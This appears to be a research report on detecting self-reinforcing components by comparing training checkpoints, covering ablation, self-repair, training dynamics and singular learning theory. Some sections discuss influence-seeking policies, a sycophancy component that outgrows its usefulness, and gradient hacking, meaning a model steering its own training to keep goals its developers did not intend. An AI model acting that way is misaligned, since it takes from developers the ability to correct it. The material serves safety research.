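# Tracking circuit formation during training to detect self-reinforcing components

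## Circuits, checkpoints and what it means for a component to gain influence

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, a long list of numbers that an automatic procedure sets over many thousands of small steps. The procedure produces no description of the parts that result. Tracking circuit formation means saving copies of the network during training and working out which internal parts have appeared, grown or faded between one copy and the next. Researchers have mostly done this to study how networks learn. A narrower safety question is whether the same comparison could expose a part whose influence on the network's behaviour keeps growing for reasons its developers never intended. As of October 2026, there is no known published case of such a part being found this way. Existing work consists of theory and a fair amount of experiment on ordinary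 components that seem harmless.

### Training and checkpoints

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.61 if the probability was one in a hundred.

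Gradient descent computes, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves all the parameters a little way in that direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ is the set of all parameters at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient (the list of slopes), and η sets the size of the step. Practical training adds refinements, but the logic is the same. The rule adjusts whichever parameters would lower the loss at that moment, and it has no term for the purpose of any part of the network.

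A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step. Most research in this area uses a few families of open models with published checkpoints. The best known is Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from random initialization to about 300 billion tokens of training. Other public records start later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares Pythia with OLMo and OLMoE, two other open models whose earliest public checkpoints come after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, respectively. One of the circuits Xu was looking for had already formed by OLMoE's first public checkpoint. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, advises students to pick 8 to 15 checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals (steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on), which catches transitions with fewer saved copies.

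### Components, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

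final vector = token's starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

The additions come from attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own term to the sum, and that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information there. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and observe the effect, so it is reasonable to call a head or an MLP a component, meaning a part of the network that can be studied alone.

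The architecture itself defines heads and MLP layers as components. It also defines the individual neurons inside an MLP, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that corresponds to a recognisable concept, typically a direction in the space of possible vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that finding a direction that controls, say, whether a model refuses a request does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

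A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, along with the connections through which information passes between them. The standard example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied across 34 transformers. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Okafor" and, some paragraphs later, "Marta" again. Call the first name A and the surname B. The model has seen A B … A, and a good guess for the next token is B. Two heads in different layers produce that guess:

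1. An earlier head, the previous-token head, copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position holding "Okafor" now also carries the information that "Marta" came before.
2. The induction head, running at the second "Marta", searches for a position that carries "Marta" as its predecessor. It finds "Okafor" and raises the probability of that token coming next.

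The circuit works for almost any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where general knowledge of language doesn't help. It needs at least two layers because the second head depends on the first head's output, and one-layer models never develop it.

### Measuring influence by ablation

To find out how much a component matters, researchers remove it and look at the damage. This is ablation. The crudest form replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output, and resample ablation puts in whatever the component produced on some unrelated text. A component's influence is the amount by which the network's outputs change as a result. The change in loss is a convenient summary of that:

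influence of c at step t = loss at step t with c ablated − loss at step t

In a hypothetical training run, a model has a loss of 3.50 at step 10,000, and removing a certain head raises it to 3.51. By step 50,000 the loss has fallen to 2.90, and removing the same head raises it to 3.10. The head's influence has therefore grown from 0.01 to 0.20. Removing it lowers the typical probability the model assigns to the right token by about 1 per cent at the earlier checkpoint and about 18 per cent at the later one. The model improved over this period, and its performance came to depend more on this head.

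An average over all text can hide a component that matters only for a narrow task, so researchers often measure the effect of ablation on a specific task. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject–verb agreement, using phrases such as "the key to the cabinet", after which "is" should be more probable than "are" despite the noun in between. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the right verb's probability and the wrong one's, and measured the fraction of it that mean ablation removed. A fraction near 1 means that the model needs the component for this task. In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, agreement depends on two heads early in training and on a different head later. Influence moved from one part of the network to another while accuracy changed little, from 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 to 94.8 per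 cent at the end of training (step 143,000).

Ablation is known to understate a component's importance when the rest of the network compensates for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares how much a head directly adds to the correct answer's score with how much that score falls when the head is removed. The paper gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score. If removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The paper finds this self-repair across model families and sizes, but the repair is partial and varies too much between tokens for a simple correction factor to account for it.

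Some of the compensation comes from backup heads, which take over a role when the head that normally fills it is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes this in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. When the heads that copy the name are ablated, later backup heads attend more to the names. Other heads, which normally suppress copying, attend to the names less, and two of these accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. Some of the compensation happens without backup heads, because transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, so removing one contribution can make the rest count for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured.

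This can systematically distort comparisons between checkpoints. The head whose influence rose from 0.01 to 0.20 may have learned to do more, or it may have been doing the same work at both checkpoints while a backup that covered for it at step 10,000 disappeared by step 50,000. A head can also take on a large role while a backup grows alongside it, in which case ablating the head alone will show almost no effect. Ablating suspected backups together with the head helps. Measuring the head's direct contribution also helps, though it misses any effect the head has through later components.

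### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

The overall loss, which developers already record, may barely change when a circuit forms, because it is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on adding large numbers. If the model suddenly learns addition and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.0004. Olsson and colleagues made the same point about arithmetic, and treated the induction head as the exception because its formation changes so many predictions at once that it leaves a visible bump in the loss curve.

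Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, give the most direct evidence that the smooth curve is made of steps. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own fixed context. A typical token sits on a high plateau, drops over a limited stretch of training, and settles on a lower plateau. They fitted each trajectory with an S-shaped curve:

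loss on token i at step a ≈ final level + Δᵢ [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))]

where σ is a function rising from 0 to 1, Δᵢ is the size of the drop, λᵢ its sharpness, and τᵢ the moment at its centre. Once lined up by τᵢ, the drops have much the same shape. Many tokens have an early τᵢ and progressively fewer a late one, and adding up the drops reproduces the smooth decline of the whole. The pattern held in runs of up to 6 billion parameters. The S-curve is a choice of fit, as Wang and colleagues say themselves, and it picks out only the main event in each token's history.

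Predicting a single token can depend on several abilities that a model learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) separates them by splitting the change in loss according to the direction in which the parameters were moving. In a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their plain loss curves recovered which digit of the answer was being predicted. Grouping them by the split curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the plain curves had hidden. These methods show when a change happened, but not which head or feature caused it. They could also easily miss a reorganisation like the one in the agreement circuit, where performance barely moves, because there may be no step in the loss to find.

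### Three kinds of growth

If the ablations are sound and a component really is gaining influence, there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for very different responses.

*Useful growth* is the ordinary case, in which gradient descent strengthens a component because doing so makes the model better at what its developers want. One example is an induction head that gains influence because text contains a lot of repetition.

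*Self-reinforcing growth* happens when a component's current strength helps make it stronger still. For example, two heads might be able to do a job equally well, but one starts out slightly stronger by chance. If the stronger head receives larger updates, its lead grows until it does the whole job. Whether training works like this depends on equations that need separate treatment. The result may be harmless, because some head had to do the job and chance determined which one did.

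*Excess growth* is growth beyond what makes the component useful for the intended task. For example, a hypothetical assistant trained on human ratings might have a component that makes its answers agree with the user. Early on, agreement helps because users are often right. But if raters also reward agreement when the user is wrong, training will keep strengthening the component after more agreement has stopped improving the answers. Gradient descent is still working properly, but the loss it lowers no longer matches what the developers intended.

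Only excess growth is a concern, and it can occur with or without self-reinforcement. In this report, a "self-reinforcing component" is one whose strength contributes to its own growth and which keeps growing beyond the point where growth is useful.

A rising curve is not enough to tell these apart. Attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, are common in ordinary language models. In Xu's sample of OLMo checkpoints, they rose from 7 per cent to 70 per cent of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints. An alarm for rapid growth would have gone off there, although there was no sign of anything harmful. The count also did not measure influence, since Xu's ablations showed that former induction heads that had turned into sinks no longer mattered to the induction task.

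To separate excess growth from useful growth, researchers need to measure at least two things at each checkpoint, which are how much the outputs change when the component is removed and how much worse the model then does at the intended task. Suppose removing a component changes 5 per cent of answers at one checkpoint and 15 per cent at a later one, but the loss in correct answers is the same at both. The additional influence is then not helping with the intended task. Researchers still have to define that task and find test cases that activate the component, and a component that acts only on rare inputs could score zero on both measures throughout training.

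## Whether training can favour a component that strengthens itself

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning can give rise to patterns that try to expand their own influence. Influence here means control over what happens, which includes more than persuading people. His examples from outside computing are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists, it tends to gain influence and can come to dominate a large system unless something competes with it or suppresses it.

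The argument for machine learning is roughly that training tries out an enormous number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps refining the ones that score well. At some level of capability, policies understand the world well enough to plan. A policy that pursued influence for its own sake would then score well too, because training keeps high-scoring policies and developers deploy them. The score alone can't distinguish it from a policy that does the intended job.

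Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would run into influence-seeking policies. He worries because many different goals would make influence useful, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He is partly reassured because training changes policies gradually, so a policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before its influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to raise its score. But if the policy still has an imperfect grasp of the goal at that point, slightly more influence-seeking would raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Overall he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it. Testing for it could backfire, since selecting systems that seem straightforward rewards them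 for seeming so.

Christiano's argument concerns whole policies, and he says that it doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern training. That makes it awkward to apply to a component such as an attention head, which has no model of the world and can't pursue a high score as a means to anything. Extending the argument to components requires either a part of the network large enough to contain something like planning, or a mechanism by which a simple part grows stronger without planning.

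### Feedback in an imperfect search

John Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, proposed a mechanism that needs no planning. He pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a high-dimensional surface. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small ridge can turn it away from a steep drop nearby. He assumes that some ridges steer the ball better than others, and that those that steer well tend to keep doing so further along. When two ridges push in different directions, the ball follows the more effective one, so it spends most of its descent alongside effective ridges. Eventually high walls, which Wentworth calls demons, hold the ball in a winding, nearly flat channel, with much lower ground on the other side of them.

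He thinks the same thing happens outside computing. Some genes bias which variant an offspring inherits, and a gene that biases offspring towards males can spread until the population dies out. A shortage of females should favour the opposite bias, but the gene can still spread if it sits on the Y chromosome. In companies, managers choose actions that look good, and some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, so that looking good has even less to do with profit. In each case, the original process relies on limited local information, and something exploits that limitation in a way that makes further exploitation easier.

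Wentworth takes the examples as proof that such loops occur, but leaves open what conditions they require. He suspects they need a rich search space with some structure. If the surface were just noise, a ridge that steered the ball well at one point would be followed by unrelated terrain, and no loop could build up.

In the discussion under the post, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not an optimiser, and that an explanation of demons has to show them making deliberate choices to reinforce themselves. Wentworth had said there that he was agnostic about whether demons are intelligent. He is interested in the selection among ridges, which he regards as a second optimiser working against the first. Ngo's objection seems right about the language of the fable, where the walls have nefarious ends. It is much weaker against the narrower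 claim that a component could keep growing through feedback alone, because a feedback loop can cause problems without having intentions.

A different commenter pointed out that an algorithm, unlike an organism, can always go back. Developers can escape a bad channel by restoring an earlier checkpoint or restarting with different random numbers, provided somebody notices the channel.

### A toy model of a takeover

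Tessellating Hills, a toy model from February 2020, turns the fable into a function that a short program can minimise:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σⱼ xⱼ Sⱼ(x), with j running from 1 to 16

The position x has 17 coordinates, x₀ to x₁₆, which all start at zero. The first term is a steady slope, so the loss falls as x₀ rises. Each Sⱼ is a fixed random pattern of hills, made by adding five sine waves, that repeats every 2π in every direction. With ε at 0.0025, the hills are tiny at first. The feedback comes from the factor xⱼ, which sets the height of pattern j. If the ridges of pattern 7 happen to deflect the descent so that x₇ increases, they become taller and deflect the descent more.

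The program takes 5,000 steps of fixed length, with some random noise added to each. There are three phases:

1. Until about step 2,500, x₀ climbs steadily while the other coordinates wander more or less at random.
2. From there to about step 4,000, a self-reinforcing combination of patterns takes hold and grows drastically, fed by the steep slope in x₀. The growth slows after step 3,500.
3. From step 4,000 on, the search sits in a local valley and x₀ stops making progress, although lower ground continues without limit.

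The model's author added the feedback by hand, multiplying each pattern by its own coordinate, and agreed that the result was contrived. The model shows that a takeover is possible in a fully observable setting, but not how often real networks contain this kind of coupling. Readers who reran the code also disagreed about what it demonstrates. A version with only two coordinates still got stuck with some random seeds but not others. One reader suspected that the search gets stuck on the first ridge that lies across its path. If so, the model lacks the competition between ridges that made Wentworth's story interesting. The fixed step length may also matter, because a steep sideways slope then leaves little of each step for movement along x₀.

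### Why useful components also feed their own growth

A far more ordinary source of feedback in neural networks is that the weights along a path multiply together. If a signal passes through N weights in turn, all equal to w at the start of training, the strength of the path is their product, a = wᴺ. Suppose the loss is ½(s − a)², which is lowest when the path has strength s. For an input of 1, removing the path would change the output by a, so strength and influence are the same in this example.

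Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns the updates into smooth motion over a time t. The growth of the path follows in three steps:

1. Changing one weight affects the output in proportion to the product of the others, so each weight moves at the rate dw/dt = wᴺ⁻¹(s − a).
2. A change in any one weight changes the strength by wᴺ⁻¹ times as much, and all N weights are changing at once.
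3. Multiplying these together gives da/dt = N w²ᴺ⁻²(s − a), or, written in terms of a alone:

da/dt = N a^(2−2/N) (s − a)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived and solved the equation for two weights, da/dt = 2a(s − a). Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, give the version for any number of weights N. They scale the loss down by a constant to make different depths comparable, so the leading factor of N drops out of their formula.

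With s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, the equation gives these values:

| Time | Strength with one weight (N = 1) | Strength with two multiplied weights (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A single weight changes fastest at the beginning, when the error is largest. In a path with two weights, each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so a weak path barely changes and a stronger one changes faster. The path's strength rises by 0.06 in the first unit of time, 0.29 in the second and 0.45 in the third, before the shrinking error slows its growth. It follows an S-curve, like those Wang and colleagues fitted to the loss on single tokens.

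So the path's current strength contributes to its growth, even in about the simplest network with layers. The same is presumably true of an induction head and the previous-token head that feeds it. Neither is much use for copying without the other, so each improvement in one increases the benefit of improving the other.

The feedback depends partly on usefulness. Saxe and colleagues showed that the time a path needs to learn is inversely proportional to s, the strength of the relationship it has to capture. At time 2, the path in the table has reached 94 per cent of its target if s is 2, but only 36 per cent if s is 1. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses linear networks whose gates switch pathways on and off, and shows that weights learn faster when more of the trained pathways share them. A component can therefore grow faster than others simply because many tasks rely on it.

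### Two components that could do the same job

The equation also shows when self-amplification picks a winner. Let two paths with strengths a and b both contribute to one target, so that the remaining error is s − a − b for both of them. The ratio a/b then changes at a relative rate of

N (a^(1−2/N) − b^(1−2/N)) (s − a − b)

With N = 2, the exponents are zero, so the bracket vanishes and the ratio never changes. Paths that start at 0.02 and 0.01 finish at 0.67 and 0.33. With N = 3, the exponents are one third, so the bracket is positive whenever a is larger, and the ratio grows. The same two paths then finish at about 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of about seven to one. If both start a hundred times smaller, the stronger path ends up doing more than 99 per cent of the job.

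An attention head is closer to the case of three multiplied weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, analysed linear self-attention, a simplified form in which a head's output depends on the product of its query, key and value weights. They call the early dynamics a rich-get-richer process, in which one head grows to full size while the others stay about as small as they were at the start. In purely linear two-layer networks, where only two weights multiply, they found instead that all the units align with the strongest pattern in the data and share it.

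Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why learning often comes in stages. While one head grows and the rest stay near zero, the network behaves like a network with a single head, and training moves it towards the best solution that one head can reach. In the larger network, that solution is a saddle, a point where the slope is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. The loss plateaus there until another head has amplified itself enough to have a noticeable effect. Then the loss drops and the process repeats.

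The theory's analysis of the dynamics covers two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture backed by simulations. Large random starting weights generally remove the effect. Adding more heads shortens the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Frontier models differ from the simplified network in all of these respects, so we can't assume that their heads grow strictly one at a time. The theory does establish that a head can come to do most of a job through an early lead and feedback, even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Whether circuits in trained language models compete like this has to be measured.

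### What stops the growth

The factor s − a limits growth in the growth equation. Self-amplification determines how fast a path grows and, with three or more weights, which of several paths becomes dominant. It does not affect the total's final value, which depends only on s, which is set by the loss.

The best argument against worrying about self-reinforcing components is that gradient flow never increases the loss, which changes at the rate dL/dt = −|∇L|². A component that made predictions worse would shrink, however strong it already was. On a fixed loss, feedback therefore can't strengthen a component past the point where strengthening it further stops reducing the loss.

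The argument is sound, but it rules out only growth that the loss penalises, and the loss isn't the same as what the developers want. A separate part of Christiano's essay discusses this gap, where training optimises for what people can easily measure (such as persuading someone) instead of what they care about (such as helping that person work out what is true). The hypothetical assistant's raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Suppose that agreement is most helpful at a strength of 0.4, but the ratings favour a strength of 1. The two-weight path in the table passes 0.4 shortly after time 2, while growing at 96 per cent of its maximum speed. Nothing in the growth curve marks the crossing. The agreement grows too strong because the ratings favour the wrong strength, and the feedback makes this happen quickly.

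Tessellating Hills also illustrates that a search can go downhill at every step and still end somewhere poor. Deep networks with many parameters are well known for avoiding bad local minima. Saxe and colleagues could go further for linear networks, where every point at which training might stall is either a saddle or one of the best solutions. The usual intuition for large networks is that a trap must slope up in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to slope up or down, independently of the others, a random point would have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of being a trap in 17 dimensions, and essentially no chance in a million dimensions.

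Demons are meant to be an exception to this reasoning, because feedback builds the walls and they are not independent of one another. One reader reran Tessellating Hills with 1,000 hill patterns for 10,000 steps, and the search still seemed to be heading for a minimum. This was a single run with untuned settings, on a function that has the feedback built in. Nobody seems to know how much of this applies to deep networks. Large networks have a reputation for training well, which is some reassurance, but that reputation comes from training runs that people judged by their loss, and a network can reach a low loss using a component its developers don't want.

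### A shortcut that grew and then shrank

At least one documented case looks like growth followed by correction. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and recorded the loss on every picture at every step. The pictures whose loss changed most came in opposed groups, with planes against a bright sky in one and other things against a bright sky in the other. Any change that lowered the loss on one group raised it on the other by a similar amount.

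Their explanation starts with an untrained network, which has no features fine enough to distinguish a bird from a plane. It responds strongly to large areas of blue, and guessing "plane" whenever there is sky reduces the loss quickly, so training amplifies the sky feature. As the feature grows, small changes in the weights have larger and larger effects on the network's output for sky pictures. The updates begin to overshoot, with one step making the network more likely to classify all sky pictures as planes and the next making it less likely, and the swings get bigger. Eventually the loss on the sky pictures of either birds or planes becomes so large that training reduces the network's reliance on sky.

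To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain sky-coloured block at successive points in training. The size of its internal response rose rapidly, then oscillated and slowly declined over thousands of steps as the network came to rely on other cues. They also trained a second type of network with a very small learning rate, which approximates gradient flow. Its response to opposing signals did not oscillate or decline, but kept growing.

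The second experiment matters more here because it shows that the size of the steps caused the correction. Under the smooth descent that theorists often analyse, the shortcut would have kept growing. Whether training restrains a questionable feature may therefore depend on the learning rate. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the oscillation acts as a useful regulariser by reducing reliance on easy signals that may not generalise.

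This case is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The researchers write that the "sky = plane" subnetwork grows and shrinks, but a footnote explains that this is loose wording for stronger connections between some outputs and whichever neurons respond to sky. They never isolated a subnetwork or removed one to measure its influence, and a large internal response can coexist with a small effect on the output. They also sorted the groups by eye. The feature began to grow because it lowered the loss, so it was useful at first, and it isn't clear at what point, if any, it became excessive. They did see similar opposing groups in transformers trained on text, for example in what follows a colon, which is often either "the" or a new line. In their tests, however, Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, followed a much smoother path than plain gradient descent, so a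 correction that depends on violent oscillation might work differently with Adam. The case shows a feature rising and falling for reasons the researchers could partly trace, but it doesn't show a component escaping the loss.

### When a component affects its own training data

Everything so far assumes that a component cannot affect the training data, which is true when a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data. It tries an action or writes an answer, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A component that changes the model's outputs therefore also changes the data the model learns from.

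The effect already shows up with two options. Let the model choose A with probability p and B otherwise, with rewards r_A and r_B, and let a single parameter θ control p through the usual logistic curve. The average update to θ is proportional to

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

If B is better, training makes A less likely, but the size of the change depends on how often the model tries both. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Real updates are also based on samples, and at p = 0.999 there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 attempts include no B, which leaves nothing to compare A with. A component that raised p early on, when A really was the better choice, could therefore persist long after B had become better, because the model would rarely try B. Developers add randomness to the model's choices partly to prevent this.

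A component can also move its own target. Imagine a coding agent with a component that favours one particular software tool. The more the agent uses the tool, the more often it lands in situations where skill with that tool pays off, and so the strength that earns the most reward rises as well. As a crude sketch, let the target be 1 + ka in place of a fixed s, where k is an invented number for how much the component shifts its own target:

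da/dt = 2a(1 + ka − a)

With k = 0 the strength settles at 1, as before. With k = 0.5 it settles at 2, and with k at 1 or above it never settles. A positive k therefore weakens or removes the limit on growth from the fixed-data case, although each update still follows the reward. Such a loop can be healthy, since practice makes further practice more rewarding for any learner. It becomes harmful when the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers want, and it can then make the resulting excess much larger than the original error in the reward. This argument covers only how the algorithm works, and the size of the effect in any real model is unknown.

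### Gradient hacking

None of these mechanisms involves a component that understands its situation. Gradient hacking is the hypothesis that a model could deliberately influence its own updates to preserve or advance goals that differ from the ones its developers are training for. Like Christiano's argument, it relies on planning. It remains theoretical and would require a model that has goals of its own and knows a good deal about its training.

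Once the training data are fixed, the loss is a fixed function of the network's parameters, and nothing inside the network can alter it. The current parameters determine only where the network is on the loss landscape and which way is down from there. This is one difficulty with the way people often imagine an agent inside a larger network, as reshaping the loss landscape so that gradient descent also serves the agent's goal. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes this picture as confused.

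That leaves two possibilities on fixed data. The parameters that suit the agent's goal might happen to have low loss too, in which case training and the agent never conflict. Or the agent might hold the network where the loss could still fall, in which case it has to withstand every update that would lower the loss. The small-step argument is a direct objection to the second possibility. The hypothesis is more plausible in reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour does affect the loss landscape.

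The main argument about whether a gradient hacker could last is that it would have to be entangled with the model's general competence. If one subnetwork did the useful work and a separate one did the hacking, training could weaken the hacking subnetwork with almost no effect on performance, and gradient descent would steadily remove it if it hurt performance even slightly. The hacking would be stable only if any small change that weakened it also made the model worse at its task. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss, so none of its steps would then weaken the hacking.

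Nobody can say with much confidence how likely such entanglement is. It would have to hold in every direction that training can explore, and a large network has an enormous number of directions in which training could separate a skill from the use the model makes of it. On the other hand, a model that plans well for one goal probably uses much of the same machinery to plan for another, so expecting a clean separation may be too optimistic.

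The entangled case would be the hardest to recognise when comparing checkpoints. Removing the component would change many outputs and make many correct answers wrong, just as happens when researchers remove a component that is growing because it is useful.

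## The view that learning has stages that loss geometry can detect

To ablate a component, researchers must first choose it and a task on which to measure the damage, which they can't do for a component nobody expected. Developmental interpretability, the research programme of Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus, tries to start without knowing the component or the task. Its working hypothesis is that much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions, which are comparatively abrupt, qualitative changes in how the network behaves or computes. If so, one general measurement might detect these transitions.

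The safety argument for detecting transitions is that developers can't extrapolate a network's behaviour through them. Between transitions the network changes slowly, so developers who test it regularly can see where its behaviour is heading. A detector would narrow a long training run to a few periods worth examining, even if nobody could describe what was forming. A progress measure, a number computed from a network's internals that rises as a particular mechanism forms, can't do this because somebody has to understand the mechanism before they can write the measure.

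The S-shaped growth of multiplied weights gives the idea some support, because it suggests that a self-reinforcing component would probably have its own fairly abrupt phase. But that phase can include both useful and excess growth, as with the assistant that learns to agree with its users. A detector could point developers to the right period of training, but they would still have to work out which part of the growth was useful.

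### Why many parameter settings give the same network

The measurement comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about twenty years. The theory covers Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameter settings can produce exactly the same predictions. Classical statistics mostly assumes this never happens and that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions.

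The assumption fails for neural networks. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights coming into such a neuron and halving the weight going out leaves the network's function unchanged. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet calls this kind of freedom to change the weights boring, because it exists more or less everywhere. He is interested in the freedom that varies from one solution to another.

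A single neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight shows the difference. While the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. If the neuron then learns to do something that nothing else in the network does, the data in the ideal case constrain ten of the eleven directions in which its weights could move, leaving only the trade-off between incoming and outgoing weights. A measure of how freely the weights can still move without affecting the output would detect this change, whatever the neuron had learned to do.

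### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is such a measure. Start from a trained solution w*, choose a small tolerance ε, and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As the tolerance tightens, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some solutions add a logarithmic factor.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so a lower λ means that more of the nearby settings survive as the standard gets stricter.

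Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate this with two parameters and an excess loss of K(u, v) = (u + v)². The calculation takes three steps:

1. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves K at zero, so the perfect solutions form a line.
2. K is below ε wherever u + v lies between −√ε and √ε, which is a strip around that line.
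3. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length within a fixed neighbourhood barely changes, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2).

The LLC is therefore 1/2, although there are two parameters. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller removes 90 per cent of the strip's area. For K = u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so the same change removes 99 per cent of the area, and the LLC is 1.

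*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the counting rule for simple cases like these. Each independent direction in which the loss rises with the square of distance adds 1/2 to the LLC. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. If the data fully determine all d parameters, the LLC is d/2. The neuron therefore adds 1/2 while it is idle, because fitting the data still requires its outgoing weight to be zero, and 5 once it is in use.

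The LLC measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance falls, not how steep its sides are. Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a wide valley. Multiplying (u + v)² by 100 makes the strip ten times narrower at every tolerance, but it still shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2.

### Why the theory predicts jumps

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameter settings rather than choosing one, and revises that distribution, called the posterior, as examples arrive. After n examples, the weight on a setting w is proportional to its initial weight times e^(−nL(w)).

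Consider the whole region around one solution. Settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight, so what counts is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the best. That volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is then roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. More accurate solutions have a lower L, and simpler ones, meaning those with more freedom, have a lower λ. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases.

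Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 20, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 100.

| Examples seen (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,821 |
| 91,400 | 9,368 | 9,368 |
| 200,000 | 20,244 | 19,221 |

With 10,000 examples, B's better accuracy doesn't make up for its complexity. The two become equally probable at about 91,400 examples. Around that point, adding only about 1,000 examples shifts the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of A to 99 to 1 in favour of B. Almost all the probability moves to a different kind of solution without any sudden change in the data. This is the phase transition that the theory describes, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises.

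The formula is an approximation for large n. The smaller terms it leaves out could shift the crossing or, as Murfet told AXRP, prevent transitions like this from showing up in a real system.

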